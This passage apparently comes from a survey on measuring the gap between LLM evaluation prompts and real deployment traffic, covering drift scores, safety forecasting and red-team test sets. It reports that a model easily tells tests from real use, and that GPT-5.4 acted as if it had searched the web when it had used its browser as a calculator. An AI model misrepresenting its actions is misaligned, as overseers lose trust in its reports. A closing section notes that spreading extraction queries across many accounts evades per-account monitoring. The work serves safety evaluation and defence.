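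A distance from ChatGPT's text does not show the direction of the move. Another generator's text can be far from both ChatGPT's text and human writing, which makes it easy to recognise, but a small move towards human writing can cause errors. As with the corrupted photographs that Xie and colleagues studied, errors depend on whether the classes move closer together and overlap.

The largest failure occurred on the second collection and had little to do with the generator. A DeBERTa-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on text from Qwen2.5-1.5B in the first collection. On the second, its AUROC was between 0.50 (no better than guessing) and 0.61 for every generator. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each collection, so they did not test whether a distance between the collections would have signalled this failure.

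### Categories instead of embeddings

A company may not be allowed to read its users' prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in an office software suite with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift labels each prompt along 21 dimensions inside the protected system. A language model chooses the labels for 17 dimensions, such as intent, subject, formality and expected length, and the system directly measures the other four, such as word count. Only the labels leave the system, and engineers compare each label's share of production prompts with its share of the evaluation set used to test new versions.

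For each dimension, ProxyDrift divides the JS divergence by ln 2 and takes the square root, which gives a distance d between 0 and 1. The running example would have a distance of 0.21. ProxyDrift then shuffles the evaluation set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and computes

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after shuffling)

Suppose 80% of production prompts and 60% of evaluation prompts are informal, and the rest are formal. The distance is 0.19. Shuffling leaves the shares unchanged half of the time and swaps them the other half, so the average distance after shuffling is 0.27 and the alignment is 0.31. Levit and colleagues call an alignment below one third "bad".

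This scale can be misleading when the categories are equally common. If production prompts are 50% formal and evaluation prompts are 51% formal, swapping the shares does not change the distance, so the alignment is zero despite the tiny difference. Shuffling also does not measure sampling noise. With 25 categories and 1,000 evaluation prompts, noise alone produces a distance of about 0.07 from a very large production sample. If the average shuffled distance were 0.6, a representative evaluation set would score about 0.89.

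The overall score is a weighted average over the dimensions. Experts set the weights, and ProxyDrift uses mutual information to reduce the weight of dimensions that repeat others. A dimension completely determined by an earlier one keeps a fifth of its weight.

Levit and colleagues compared three evaluation sets for creating Excel files with a week of production traffic in April 2026. The existing hand-made set scored 0.284. A synthetic set that matched the share of every label scored 0.897, and another that also preserved relationships between labels scored 0.917. The gap between the synthetic sets is small because the score compares one dimension at a time, so it hardly penalises combinations that no real user would produce, such as a legal document in a casual tone.

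The product scored lower on the synthetic evaluation set than on the hand-made one. On a five-point scale, average accuracy fell from 4.29 to 3.71 and reliability from 3.85 to 3.44. Levit and colleagues conclude that conventional test sets inflate scores. This is plausible, but they give no corresponding scores for real prompts, so the synthetic set could also be harder than real prompts are.

Matching the labels is also weak evidence of whether users are satisfied. In 5,293 interactions that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the most informative dimension improved predictions of the rating by only 0.015 nats, out of an entropy of about 0.6 nats.

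### Test prompts and real traffic

Before releasing a model, laboratories usually test it on prompts written or chosen to provoke failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such tests with real ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5.2 complete interactions, including the model's responses, and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the interactions in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of production interactions. Obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made the tests recognizable.

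The detector classifies data by its source label, so its results give lower bounds on the distance. With equal shares of test and production data, these rates imply a JS divergence of at least 0.56 nats, out of a possible 0.69, and a total variation of at least 0.93. If a model had no failures in testing, the upper limit that total variation places on its failure rate in real interactions would therefore be at least 93%. Nobody expects a failure rate that high, but ruling it out requires an argument that doesn't rely on the distance.

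Williams and colleagues avoided most of this gap by testing on real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, had the new model write a replacement, and counted how often it misbehaved. Forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic differed from the actual rates after release by an average factor of 1.75. With prompts from WildChat, which were two to three years old, the factor was 2.44. The more representative prompts therefore gave better forecasts, although the old ones were still informative.

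Differences in prompts were not the main cause of the worst forecasting errors. In 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7, which was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers also regenerated responses to GPT-5.4's own traffic, which removed any shift in the prompts. They estimated that, with a perfect copy of the production environment, older prompts would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the remaining error came from differences in the software around the model, which a distance between prompts cannot detect.

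*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real prompts from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. Prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of about 0.18, compared with 0.06 between test prompts and real ones. Sliced Wasserstein distance and MMD also separated the test sets from the real prompts, but the two test sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real prompts (0.014 to 0.020).

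### When the prompts that matter are rare

A safety test can be useful even if its prompts are far from ordinary traffic. If one real prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, would contain no dangerous prompts 95% of the time. Such a sample would match the traffic almost perfectly but would be nearly useless as a safety test. Kaur notes that AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

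The same problem affects monitoring, because an average over all prompts dilutes a change in the rare ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and the share of requests for help with weapons rises from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The total variation changes by only 0.0001, far below the noise floor of any distance in this section. But the daily count of these requests rises from about 100 to 200, which is ten standard deviations above normal. Counting a known category can therefore reveal a change that a distance over all prompts would miss, if a classifier recognises the category reliably.

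Counting does not help with dangers nobody has named, and sampling may miss them too. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correcting the estimated rates. This reduces the data needed only if the engineers can guess where to look. Old conversations may also contain nothing that would trigger a failure involving a new tool.

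Distances are more useful when the harmful prompts arrive together. In a model extraction attack, someone sends many queries to train a copy of the model on the answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query can look plausible on its own while the whole window of queries departs from normal traffic. If the queries come from one account, they may be a tiny share of the service's traffic but all of that account's window. Comparing each account separately with normal use therefore keeps other users' traffic from diluting them. An attacker who spreads the queries over thousands of accounts would dilute them again.
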